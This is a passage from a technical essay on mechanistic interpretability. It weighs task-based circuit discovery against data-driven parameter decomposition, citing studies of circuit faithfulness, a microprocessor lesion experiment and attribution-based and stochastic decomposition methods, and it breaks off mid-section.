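Even for a well-chosen task, contrasting prompts can hide part of the mechanism. The blog post *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* describes a hypothetical part of GPT-2 small that recognises indirect-object sentences and activates the right attention heads. The contrasting sentences have the same grammar, so this part might respond to them in the same way. If it did, replacing its output with the average over those sentences would change nothing, and Wang and colleagues would not have found it. Nobody has shown that such a part exists, but according to the post, it could be more complicated than the circuit they found.

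A philosopher who agrees with Craver and colleagues that "there is no mechanism of the worm" could accept all of this and say that an incomplete list of phenomena just means there are more mechanisms to discover. That position is consistent, but nobody can use the task-relative account to take a whole network apart until they get a complete list of phenomena from somewhere else.

### One task, several mechanisms

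Researchers also can't assume that each task on their list has its own mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a model reads something like "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B" and then has to say what box A contains. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping 5% of the connections each time:

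| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks barely work on each other's prompts, so they seem to be different mechanisms. Yet the mixture produced a single circuit that was faithful on both tasks. All but 2% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who thought the mixture was a single task would have seen a high score and no sign of a problem.

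Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within ordinary tasks. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither. For example, a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

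Most of these failures are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because a circuit that works in only one direction might contain the other variant's mechanism along with something extra. The seven pairs that failed both ways are stronger evidence, and some of them involve the indirect-object task. Franco and colleagues also found that the circuits for this task fall into clusters, which depend on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia, another family of language models.

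A defender of the task-relative account could fairly reply that recalling the first item and recalling the eighth are two tasks. But this reply works only after someone has discovered where to divide the task, and the faithfulness score can be high even when the task needs dividing.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The opposite problem arises when one part serves many tasks. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates this by applying the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely, a simulated MOS 6502. This chip has 3,510 transistors and was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

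They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start:

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two of the games fail to start | 385 |

Some transistors in the last row were necessary for only one of the games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game happens to use some of these operations and not others. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call some of them the Donkey Kong transistors, a conclusion Jonas and Kording describe as "grossly misleading". The results are therefore little help in working out what a transistor does, and they probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

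Jonas and Kording think the experiment might have been more informative if they had isolated a single function, perhaps by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. So they object more to the choice of tasks than to using tasks at all. Someone who removed transistors while the chip only added might well find the adder. But she would already have to know that chips add, and people who study brains or language models don't have comparable knowledge of those systems.

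The experiment also shows how the data-driven account could go wrong. Three games allow only eight patterns of results, so grouping the transistors by the games they matter to would put all 1,560 essential ones together, even though they do different jobs. To separate them, a researcher would need to test many more situations, probably much shorter than a whole game.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something similar in language models. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions, in five models. Then they removed each circuit and measured the accuracy on its own task and on the other five. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual neurons:

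| | Heads and whole MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's prompts (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses if its own circuit goes, compared with another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of larger parts, removing the addition circuit from a model typically harms another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts, 14 of them MLPs, belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. These parts matter to each task without being specific to any of them. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but they vary so much from prompt to prompt that it is hard to say what the circuit for a task is.

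Testing one task at a time can miss how a network works even when the list of tasks is complete, because tasks can share parts of the network. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a small network trained on 36 named tasks, each of which was to predict one class of facts about animals. A layer of 24 units signals to the rest of the network which task to do. Nam and colleagues switched units off in different combinations and recorded which combinations still allowed correct answers. Knowing whether a single unit was on reduced the uncertainty about the task by only about 4%, while knowing the state of all 24 reduced it by about 83%. The units are therefore useful in combination, and a list of the tasks that each unit matters to would miss most of what they do together.

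### The choices that remain

Testing a model on a task requires choosing prompts and a way to score the answers, and these choices can make the same model's accuracy look quite different. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that GPT-2 small gets the indirect object right 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* requires "Mary" to be the model's next token and finds an accuracy of 79.7%.

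The type of ablation also matters. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to carry out known algorithms. It did badly when they patched in activations from other inputs, but recovered one of the circuits perfectly when they used zeros. Geng and colleagues found, however, that zeros are not always the better choice.

Geng and colleagues tested whether a better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, indicates a better circuit. They compared circuits of equal size in pairs, counting as better the one whose answers matched the intact model's more often on new prompts. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found for four tasks, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

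Some disagreement between the tests is unavoidable because KL divergence compares probabilities, while the other test only counts matching answers, and a tiny change in probability can sometimes change an answer. But a further experiment suggests that the ablation itself also causes disagreement. For the task with the dates of wars, Geng and colleagues altered a known circuit in various ways and compared the results. Using the same circuits and the same test of their answers, they found that the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the missing signals with those from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros.

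Their explanation is that an ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work on unusual inputs. To check this, they took 100 cases in which the wrong circuit had persistently scored better than the right one and restored some of the intact model's signals. In 96 of them, the right circuit then scored better.

The circuit found also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching. For the same task, with heads and MLPs as the parts, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

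Defenders of the task-relative account can say that the prompts and the score help specify a task, so changing them changes the phenomenon, but they can't say this about the ablation or the search method. If changing either of those gives a different circuit for the same task, then the task alone has not determined the mechanism. The data-driven account has the same problem with ablations, since its supporters also use them to decide when a part is in use.

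### Finding tasks in the data

The most direct way to get the missing list of tasks is from the network itself. The blog post on task structure recommends this, because researchers could then "discover the tasks rather than guess them". The post warns that a dataset assembled by a person may not be a natural group for the model. The dataset might leave out inputs that the model processes in the same way as those included, or combine inputs that it processes very differently.

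The post lists ways to measure how similarly a model processes two tasks or inputs. A researcher could compare the activations they produce, or check whether training on one improves performance on the other. She could also ablate each part of the model and see whether the same ablations harm performance on both. She could then use the similarity between individual inputs to sort them into clusters, and treat each cluster as a task.

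Michaud and colleagues had already tried a version of this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suspected that language models learn many separate skills, which they called quanta. To find some, they took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient, a list of numbers measuring how a slight change to each weight would affect the model's error. If the model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, the two gradients should be similar. They therefore put tokens with similar gradients in the same cluster.

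Many of the resulting 400 clusters made sense, though not all. Most contained a single repeated token, but the model usually predicted it for a consistent reason. In one cluster, the tokens were different numbers, and the model was continuing numerical sequences. The algorithm found this task even though its designers hadn't specified it.

Michaud and colleagues call their method "neither very principled nor scalable". They chose the number of clusters themselves, and they used the smallest model in the Pythia family because the method requires a lot of computation. That model has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. The method also assumes that the model uses just one skill to predict each token, which they consider unrealistic. As model size increased, predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contributed.

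The bicycle notebook shows why this assumption matters. Sorting inputs into clusters is like grouping the notebook's columns instead of its rows. A climb at night needs the same parts as a climb by day, plus the lamp and its battery, so the two climbs would be grouped together, as would the two stops. The mechanic would find climbing and stopping but miss lighting, because the lamp is never on unless the bicycle is also climbing or stopping.

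Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, then looked for a circuit for each cluster. From ordinary text, they produced thousands of circuits almost automatically, using sparse-autoencoder features as the parts. The features included some for continuing a repeated sequence and some for continuing an ordered one, two behaviours that other researchers had already studied with hand-picked prompts. They called evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem".

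*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) builds on their method to group the features themselves, putting together those that repeatedly play the same role across a set of circuits. In circuits that continue number sequences, one group detects an opening bracket and another detects repeated text. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), a growing body of other work studies how models acquire skills during training, and in what order. That work might explain why a skill appears, but it doesn't produce a complete list of skills.

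Rai and colleagues provide the most careful test of whether clusters correspond to mechanisms. For each prompt, they recorded which connections seemed to matter, then grouped prompts with similar records and found a circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. They also tested the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions, and the method put the two variants largely into different groups. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs when the prompts were grouped at random.

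For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The algorithm also still relied on information from the researchers, who assembled the prompts from tasks they knew and, for variants of a single task, specified how many groups to make. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms.

This reply works in part. Researchers can find tasks they didn't think of beforehand, but no one has come close to a complete list for even a small language model. If they succeeded, they would also have reversed the order of explanation in the task-relative account, where the task determines which parts form the mechanism. Researchers who cluster inputs by the weights or connections the network uses on them are using the parts to determine the task, so anyone who defends the account this way has already accepted much of the data-driven one.

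### Behaviours that are not benchmark tasks

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, offer a different defence. They agree with the new mechanists that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon, but they think interpretability researchers have too narrow an idea of what a phenomenon can be. Besides measuring success on a benchmark, researchers can look for surprising behaviour in unusual cases, patterns in how a model breaks down, and other signs that it is using one algorithm rather than another. They can then revise their description of the phenomenon as they learn about the mechanism.

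When Wang and colleagues repeated Mary's name in the indirect-object study, the model made many more mistakes, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Their account of the circuit did not cover this case because none of the original or contrasting sentences repeated both names. The result gave them a new phenomenon to explain, which they could not have found by measuring accuracy on the original task.

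Williams and colleagues thus have a good answer to the complaint that investigators find only what they set out to test, because a researcher who explores a model's odd behaviour will come across things she didn't expect. But she has no way of knowing when she has finished. If some parts of the network belong to none of her circuits, she has probably missed something. Even if every part belongs to a circuit, her list may be incomplete, because a part she has assigned to one task might also serve another she has never seen.

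## Defining a mechanism by when the network uses it across its training data

Without a list of tasks, researchers can still ask on which training inputs a network needs each of its parts.

Braun and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. They call the vectors that add up to a network's weights its parameter components, and they propose that its mechanisms are the components that give the shortest description of what it does, averaged over its training data. Bushnaq and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, look for components that meet four requirements:

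- **Parameter faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, the network needs as few components as possible.
- **Mechanistic faithfulness:** on any one input, researchers can remove the components it doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- **Simplicity:** each component contains as little machinery as possible.

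The weights θ are the sum of C components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C. To test the components on an input x, researchers multiply each one by a number called a mask. Components that the network needs on x get a mask of 1. The other components can get any masks between 0 and 1, and the output should stay about the same.

The phrase "in any combination" makes the third requirement strict. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel each other. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as needed.

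This definition uses no task or score for success, since researchers only check whether the network's output changes. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, contrast this approach with circuit discovery. Even when they decompose a network on a chosen subset of its data, they supply only the inputs and then try to "read the task off" the components.

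Braun and colleagues think anyone who found components like these could justifiably say they had found the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues call them only "strong candidates", and add that one would first have to accept that networks other than toy models have such mechanisms.

### The assumption behind it

The definition is useful only if some of a network's mechanisms go unused on most inputs. For example, a language model that stores the fact that the sky is blue presumably doesn't use it when closing a bracket.

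In *41*, a 2025 episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Lee Sharkey, a co-author of both papers, about small networks trained to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Sharkey thought that such a network might use all its mechanisms all the time, in which case the method would just return the original network. He was willing to accept that result because these networks are unusual and he cares more about language models.

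He also described the opposite case, in which two separate three-layer networks, each handling half of the data, are packed into one. Splitting the combined network into its three layers gives three components, and every input needs all three. Splitting each layer in two gives six components, but each input needs only three of them, and each is half the size, so the six components are the better description even though there are more of them.

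### Why they look in the weights

Braun and colleagues argue that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes the same argument, but states the claim about training as a condition.

They also have more specific reasons for describing a mechanism as a vector with one entry for every weight. Such a vector can cover a mechanism that is spread over several layers, and it can describe any amount of the network's computation, from all of it (the full set of weights) to none of it (a vector of zeros).

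Even if training encoded the mechanisms in the weights, researchers might not be able to subtract them one at a time. Doing so relies on what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, the assumption that mechanisms combine by addition. The assumption held approximately in the toy networks they studied, but they say it is an empirical question whether it holds in larger ones.

### The shortest description

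Suppose a network has five parts, each a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, and six training inputs:

| Part | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | needed | needed | – | – | – | – |
| B | needed | needed | – | – | – | – |
| C | – | – | needed | needed | needed | – |
| D | – | – | needed | – | – | – |
| E | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed | needed |

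If we group parts with identical rows, as the bicycle mechanic did, we get four mechanisms. A and B form one, and C, D and E are each a separate mechanism. Braun and colleagues justify this kind of grouping by counting bits.

Imagine that a researcher has to tell a colleague which components the network needs on each input. Picking one component out of a list of C takes log₂ C bits, so 2 bits for a list of four. She also has to describe what is in the component, which costs some number of bits, α, for each rank-one piece. The cost for an input x is therefore:

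cost(x) = sum, over the components needed on x, of (log₂ C + α × rank of the component)

The rank here is the total over all the weight matrices that the component touches. The best set of components is the one with the lowest average cost over the training data.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why they count both a component's name and its contents by imagining two kinds of recipient. Someone who receives descriptions of a whole dataset can get the list of components once and then needs only their names, while someone who receives a description of a single input has no list and needs the contents. The number α sets how much weight the second kind of recipient gets.

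If A and B are separate components, input 1 requires two names and two rank-one pieces for them. If they are a single component, it requires one name and the same two pieces. Merging them saves a name and costs nothing. Here are the totals for all six inputs, with α set to 8 bits:

| Grouping | Names | Contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part separate | 32.5 | 112 | 144.5 |
| A with B | 24.0 | 112 | 136.0 |
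| A with B, and C with D | 17.4 | 128 | 145.4 |
| All five together | 0 | 240 | 240.0 |

Merging C with D also saves names, but the researcher would then have to describe D on inputs 4 and 5, where the network doesn't need it. If she merged all five parts into one component, she wouldn't need to name it, because there would be no others to choose from, but she would have to describe all five parts on every input. A single component therefore doesn't give the shortest description, even though no input could need fewer than one.

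The result depends on α, which researchers have to choose. When α is zero, the contents of components are not penalized, and the whole network becomes one component. As α grows, merging two parts becomes worthwhile only if the network almost never uses one without the other. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition.

The formula is also only a rough measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the weights a network needs is not the same as a short description of its computation, and that they lack a principled measure of how simple a component is. Rank serves as a substitute, but according to Braun and colleagues, a computation spread over several layers may have a higher rank than essentially the same computation in one layer, and so look more complicated than it is.

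### Why not a separate component for every input?

We could instead give each input its own component, containing copies of whatever the network needs for that input. Input 1 gets a component made of A, B and E, and input 4 gets one made of C and E. Every input then needs exactly one of the six components. The names take 15.5 bits in total and the contents still take 112, for a total of 127.5 bits, which is fewer than the four mechanisms take.

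So a lookup table scores better on the formula alone. With realistic numbers, the saving on names is much larger. Naming 200 components out of 10,000 takes about 2,660 bits, while naming one out of a billion takes 30.

The trouble arises partly because the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the list of components. At 8 bits per rank-one piece, the list takes 40 bits for the four mechanisms and 112 for the lookup table. Including it makes the total description shorter for the four mechanisms (176 bits against 239.5). Bushnaq and colleagues omit the list because its size becomes negligible when the dataset is large. That is true if the list stays the same length, but a lookup table gets longer with every new input.

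Bushnaq and colleagues rule out the lookup table in a different way. They point out that its components need not contain anything from the original network, as long as each gives the right output on its own input. The components could even add up to the network's weights, because one can always add another component that equals the difference and isn't needed for any input.

But the lookup table fails the test of mechanistic faithfulness. On input 1, the network doesn't need the component for input 2, so researchers should be able to leave it in or take it out without changing the output. If they leave it in, the network has two copies of A, B and E, and its output will generally change. The four mechanisms don't have this problem, because C and D don't affect the output on input 1.

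Filan raised a milder version of the same worry. Suppose one input needs components 1, 3 and 5, and another needs 2, 4 and 6. Each input needs only three components, but there are six in total and some may be duplicates, so Filan asked why not minimise the total. Sharkey replied that the total should be small, and that training should make the components converge if both inputs rely on the same machinery. The ban on interference seems a more direct answer, because if component 2 were a copy of component 1, leaving it in on the first input would double that machinery's effect.

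The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Input 1 needs A, B and E, and input 3 needs C, D and E. A network containing all five should still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could explain a few inputs, then all text of one kind, and eventually everything the network does. With a lookup table, adding the explanation of one input could make the explanation of another wrong.

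### Merging parts that usually go together

A full parameter component takes up as much memory as the network itself, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Researchers then combine these into full components.

Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by description length. They start with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merge two groups, favouring the pairs that most reduce the total description length. They continue until only one group remains, then go back to the point where merging stopped reducing the description length. A group can contain subcomponents from several layers, and it counts as needed on an input if any of its members is needed.

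This procedure can merge subcomponents whose rows differ. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that a name takes 10 bits, and the network needs each of two rank-one subcomponents on 100 inputs, 80 of them shared. Keeping them separate takes 200 names and 200 descriptions, or 2,000 + 200α bits. Merging them gives a rank-two component that the network needs on 120 inputs, and the total becomes 1,200 + 240α bits. Merging takes fewer bits if α is below 20.

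More generally, if c is the fraction of one subcomponent's inputs on which the network also needs the other, and it needs both equally often, merging them pays when

α < (c ÷ (1 − c)) × (log₂ C ÷ 2)

With 1,024 components and α at 8, they merge if c is above about 0.62. If c is 1, they merge at any α. Grouping by identical use is therefore the limiting case of a rule that also groups parts with similar uses, and α determines how similar the uses must be.

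### Changing the inputs changes the mechanisms

If we remove inputs 4 and 5 from the example, the network needs C only on input 3, just like D, so C and D merge, leaving three mechanisms. The network itself has not changed, but we have lost the only evidence that C could work without D.

Filan made a similar point about cars. Whenever a car is running, its steering wheel has some angle and its speedometer shows some speed. If both are always in use, the method would treat them as one mechanism, although nobody would call them that. Sharkey first replied that the answer depends on which function of the car one wants to understand, which seems to make the definition depend on a chosen task again. Filan then suggested that a mechanic could distinguish the two by testing the speedometer on a treadmill, where the steering doesn't matter. Sharkey agreed that researchers need to include all the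 situations in which mechanisms might operate separately.

A narrow set of inputs can also leave the parts themselves undetermined, before anyone groups them. Suppose the network uses the matrix W from earlier, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and only ever receives the input (1, 1). Piece A, with both rows (1.5, 1.5), gives the same output as W, (3, 3), and so does a piece with both rows (3, 0). In both cases the rest of W contributes nothing. The two pieces differ on the input (1, −1), where A gives (0, 0) and the other gives (3, 3), but the network never receives that input, so its data provides no reason to choose between them.

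Vigouroux and Sharkey found this problem in a 12-layer language model. They decomposed it using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The resulting subcomponents reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but removing any of them badly damaged its predictions on other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey also included general text, they found subcomponents whose removal erased these two completions and left the model's other predictions almost unchanged. Both decompositions explained the two prompts, so telling which was better required testing them on other text.

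Sharkey advises using as much data as possible and looking for structure before deciding what questions to ask. This makes mechanisms less likely to merge by accident, but it can't separate mechanisms that the training data never separates.

### How this differs from describing activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders also learn from a large body of data without anyone specifying a task. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input using a few active features at a time. Filan suggested that parameter decomposition is "almost just a sparse autoencoder for the network". Sharkey agreed that the two have many parallels, since both look for a short description with few active pieces. But he said an autoencoder describes the results of a network's computations, while he wants to describe the computations themselves.

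A transcoder is a new function that imitates a layer, so its features are not parts of the layer itself. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to relate a transcoder's account to the weights that perform the layer's computation, or to predict how the network will behave on other kinds of input. By contrast, if researchers remove some parameter components, what remains is still part of the original network and has the same architecture.

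Another difference is the number of pieces. When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and it isn't clear where to stop. For example, Sharkey mentions that networks can represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A transcoder could have seven features, one for each day, but a network could move every day to the next with a single rank-two operation that rotates the circle a seventh of a turn. A researcher with seven features would have a longer description and might miss the rotation.

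Braun and colleagues say that parameter components can't split in this way because the components would then no longer sum to the network's weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since adding a leftover component can make any collection sum to the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues instead attribute it to the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination. This seems right, because if seven narrow components each did the rotation for one day, the other six would usually interfere when left in.

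### Defining features through mechanisms

The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. Braun and colleagues discuss three candidates and find problems with each:

| A feature is… | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any function of the input | "Cat or car" is then as good a feature as "cat" |
| A property that people can interpret | This excludes concepts that people don't yet understand |
| A property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron | This defines the features of one network by the neurons of another |

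One proposal defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A network has a cat feature if it has a mechanism that it needs when the input contains a cat. It has a "cat or car" feature only if it has a mechanism specifically for that combination. People don't have to understand the property, and the definition doesn't depend on any other network.

The definition suits some mechanisms better than others. In the five-part example, the network needs E on every input, so the matching feature would be a property that every input has, which would not help us understand E. Braun and colleagues say that parameter components are better thought of as steps in the network's algorithm than as representations of the input, and a step that occurs on every input need not correspond to any feature.

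In an online discussion of the proposal, one researcher objected that people who study activations could also define features through mechanisms. They could call a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features a mechanism, and then define a feature as whatever property of the input activates that circuit. This way of defining features would then not be an advantage of working with weights.

The objection is correct about the wording. But if circuits are built out of features, defining features by the circuits they activate is circular unless there is another way to decide what circuits are made of. Braun and colleagues avoid this circularity by defining mechanisms without mentioning features. Whether their definition of a feature is better in practice depends on whether researchers can find components in a real network that meet the four requirements.

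## How parameter decomposition finds the parts

Researchers find the components by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks, because there are infinitely many ways to write a network's weights as a sum and they can't check them all. They start with random components. At each step, they measure how far the components are from meeting each requirement, combine the measurements into a single number called the loss, and adjust the components slightly to reduce it. The network they are decomposing stays fixed throughout.

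Researchers have developed three versions of this procedure: attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (April 2026). They first test such a method on toy models, which are tiny networks whose mechanisms they think they already know.

### Five features in two dimensions

One toy model, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition, receives five numbers, squeezes them into two, and tries to recover the original five. Each number stands for a feature. It is 0 (absent) 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model computes

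output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b shifts each output by a fixed amount. Each column of W is the direction in which the model stores one feature. After training, the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

W has rank two, so two rank-one pieces are enough to build it. One piece could hold the top row and the other the bottom row, but almost every feature would then need both pieces, because nearly every corner of the pentagon has nonzero horizontal and vertical coordinates. Researchers can also split W into five pieces, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Each piece then contributes only when its own feature is present.

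The five-way split needs fewer pieces per input on average than the two-row split. An input contains 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 features on average, and each feature needs one piece, so the five-way split needs 0.25 pieces on average. The two-row split needs both pieces for the 23% of inputs that contain any feature, which averages to about 0.45. The five-way split needs more pieces only when an input contains three or more features, which happens about once in 860 inputs.

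Wᵀ is harder to split, because the five stored directions overlap. Suppose each column of W has length 1.2, each entry of b is −0.45, and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1:

| Output | WᵀWx | After adding b | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.16 | −1.61 | 0 |

The pieces of Wᵀ for features 2 to 5 all respond to feature 1, although their own features are absent. This is interference, which the ReLU removes. If we remove the piece for feature 3, the third output changes from −1.61 to −0.45 before the ReLU and is still 0 afterwards. If we remove the piece for feature 2, the second output changes from −0.01 to −0.45, which also becomes 0. Removing only part of a piece gives a value in between. Each piece affects only its own output, so we can remove the four unneeded pieces in any combination.

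Braun and colleagues therefore take the five columns to be the model's true mechanisms, which a decomposition method should recover.

### Estimating influence with gradients

In attribution-based decomposition, Braun and colleagues train the parameter components P_c with three losses. The simplest measures whether the components add up to the network's weights θ:

faithfulness loss = sum over all weights i of (θᵢ − sum over components c of P_c,ᵢ)²

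The minimality loss requires knowing which components matter on a given input. Removing them in every combination would take far too long, so Braun and colleagues estimate each component's influence from gradients. The gradient ∂f_o/∂θᵢ measures how fast output o changes as weight i changes. Multiplying it by the component's entry for that weight, then adding over all the weights, gives an estimate of how much the output would change without the component. They combine these estimates for all d outputs into an attribution:

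A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) × sum over o of ( sum over i of ∂f_o/∂θᵢ × P_c,ᵢ )² ]

They then add together only the k components with the highest attributions, which gives a new set of weights κ(x), and run the network with those:

minimality loss = D( f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)) )

D measures how much two outputs differ, for example by squared error or KL divergence. The loss is small if the top k components are enough to reproduce the original output. In practice, the method picks the top components for a whole batch of inputs at once, so an input with several features can use more components than an input with one.

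Penalizing rank would keep components simple, but rank changes in whole steps and gradient descent needs something that changes smoothly. The penalty uses singular values instead. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices whose read directions are at right angles to each other, as are their write directions. The singular values λ are the sizes of these matrices, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

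simplicity loss = sum over the top k components, and over their singular values, of |λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

If p is 0.5, a component with singular values 1 and 0 adds 1 to the simplicity loss, while a component with singular values 0.5 and 0.5 adds 1.41. The total loss is the faithfulness loss plus β times the minimality loss plus α times the simplicity loss. The researchers choose the weights α and β.

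On the five-feature model, this method found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that they shrink because the simplicity loss, which favours small singular values as well as few of them, conflicts with the minimality loss.

Braun and colleagues also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. It receives 100 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and for each number x it should return x + ReLU(x), so 0.5 becomes 1 and −0.5 stays the same. The network spreads each function over several neurons, since it could compute only half of the functions if each neuron handled one. They found a component for each function, again with some shrinkage. When they removed half of the components at random, the output usually changed little as long as the components for the current input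 stayed. But some components also helped compute a second function, and removing those caused larger errors.

More components had this flaw when the 50 neurons were split between two layers. The method did worst on a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand, in which 40 neurons approximate four wavy functions. Small changes to the method's settings gave very different results, and they say they cherry-picked the decomposition they present. Even that decomposition put some weights in the wrong component.

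The method uses a lot of memory. Decomposing a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 full components would mean storing 280 billion numbers. Researchers also have to guess k, the number of components to keep, and the results depend heavily on the guess.

Estimates from the gradients can also be badly wrong. For example, an attention head might choose between two tokens whose scores are equal except that one component raises the first token's score by 10. The head then gives that token 99.995% of its attention. Changing the score slightly has almost no effect at this point, so the estimate is that removing the component would lower the token's share by about 0.05 percentage points, when the share would actually fall to 50%.

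### Learning what can go

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each rank-one subcomponent of a weight matrix W is U_cV_cᵀ, where V_c is its read direction and U_c its write direction. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but each subcomponent takes only 3,840 numbers to store.

Instead of ranking subcomponents by gradients, they define a causal importance g for each one, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the input. If g is 0, researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent completely, partly or not at all without changing the output. If g is 1, they have to keep all of it. In general, the subcomponent's mask can be anything from g to 1:

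mask = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is any number from 0 to 1

If g is 0.95, for example, researchers can remove at most 5% of the subcomponent.

Measuring g directly would again take too many experiments, so they train a predictor for each subcomponent. This is a tiny neural network, typically with 16 hidden neurons, that receives a single number: the dot product of V_c with the activations entering the matrix. From this it computes g. The subcomponents and their predictors learn together, using four losses:

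- **Faithfulness:** (1/N) × sum over all N weights of (the original weight − the sum of the subcomponents' values for it)². As before, this is zero if the parts add up to the network.
- **Stochastic reconstruction:** the average, over random draws of r, of D( f(x; W′(r)), f(x; W) ), where W′(r) stands for the masked weights. This is small if the output survives random removals. One draw per training step proved sufficient.
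- **Layerwise reconstruction:** the same average with masks in only one matrix at a time. Masking every matrix at once gives a noisy signal, and this loss steadies it.
- **Importance:** the sum over all subcomponents of gᵖ, with p above 0. This is small if the network needs few subcomponents.

If training used only the reconstruction losses, the predictors could give every subcomponent an importance of 1, and no subcomponent would be removed. The importance loss lowers these values until further removal would harm the output. Splitting a needed subcomponent into two halves doesn't reduce the loss, because both halves would then be needed.

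Researchers no longer have to guess how many parts an input needs, although they still have to choose how heavily to weight the importance loss. Shrinkage should also disappear, since the loss penalizes a subcomponent's importance rather than its size. Subcomponents with an importance of zero still receive random masks, so training can correct them if they are wrong. In the attribution-based method, training did not correct components outside the top k.

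### Why the removals must work in any combination

Researchers use random masks instead of simply removing every subcomponent whose importance is 0, because the simpler method can go wrong. A fan of arrows illustrates how.

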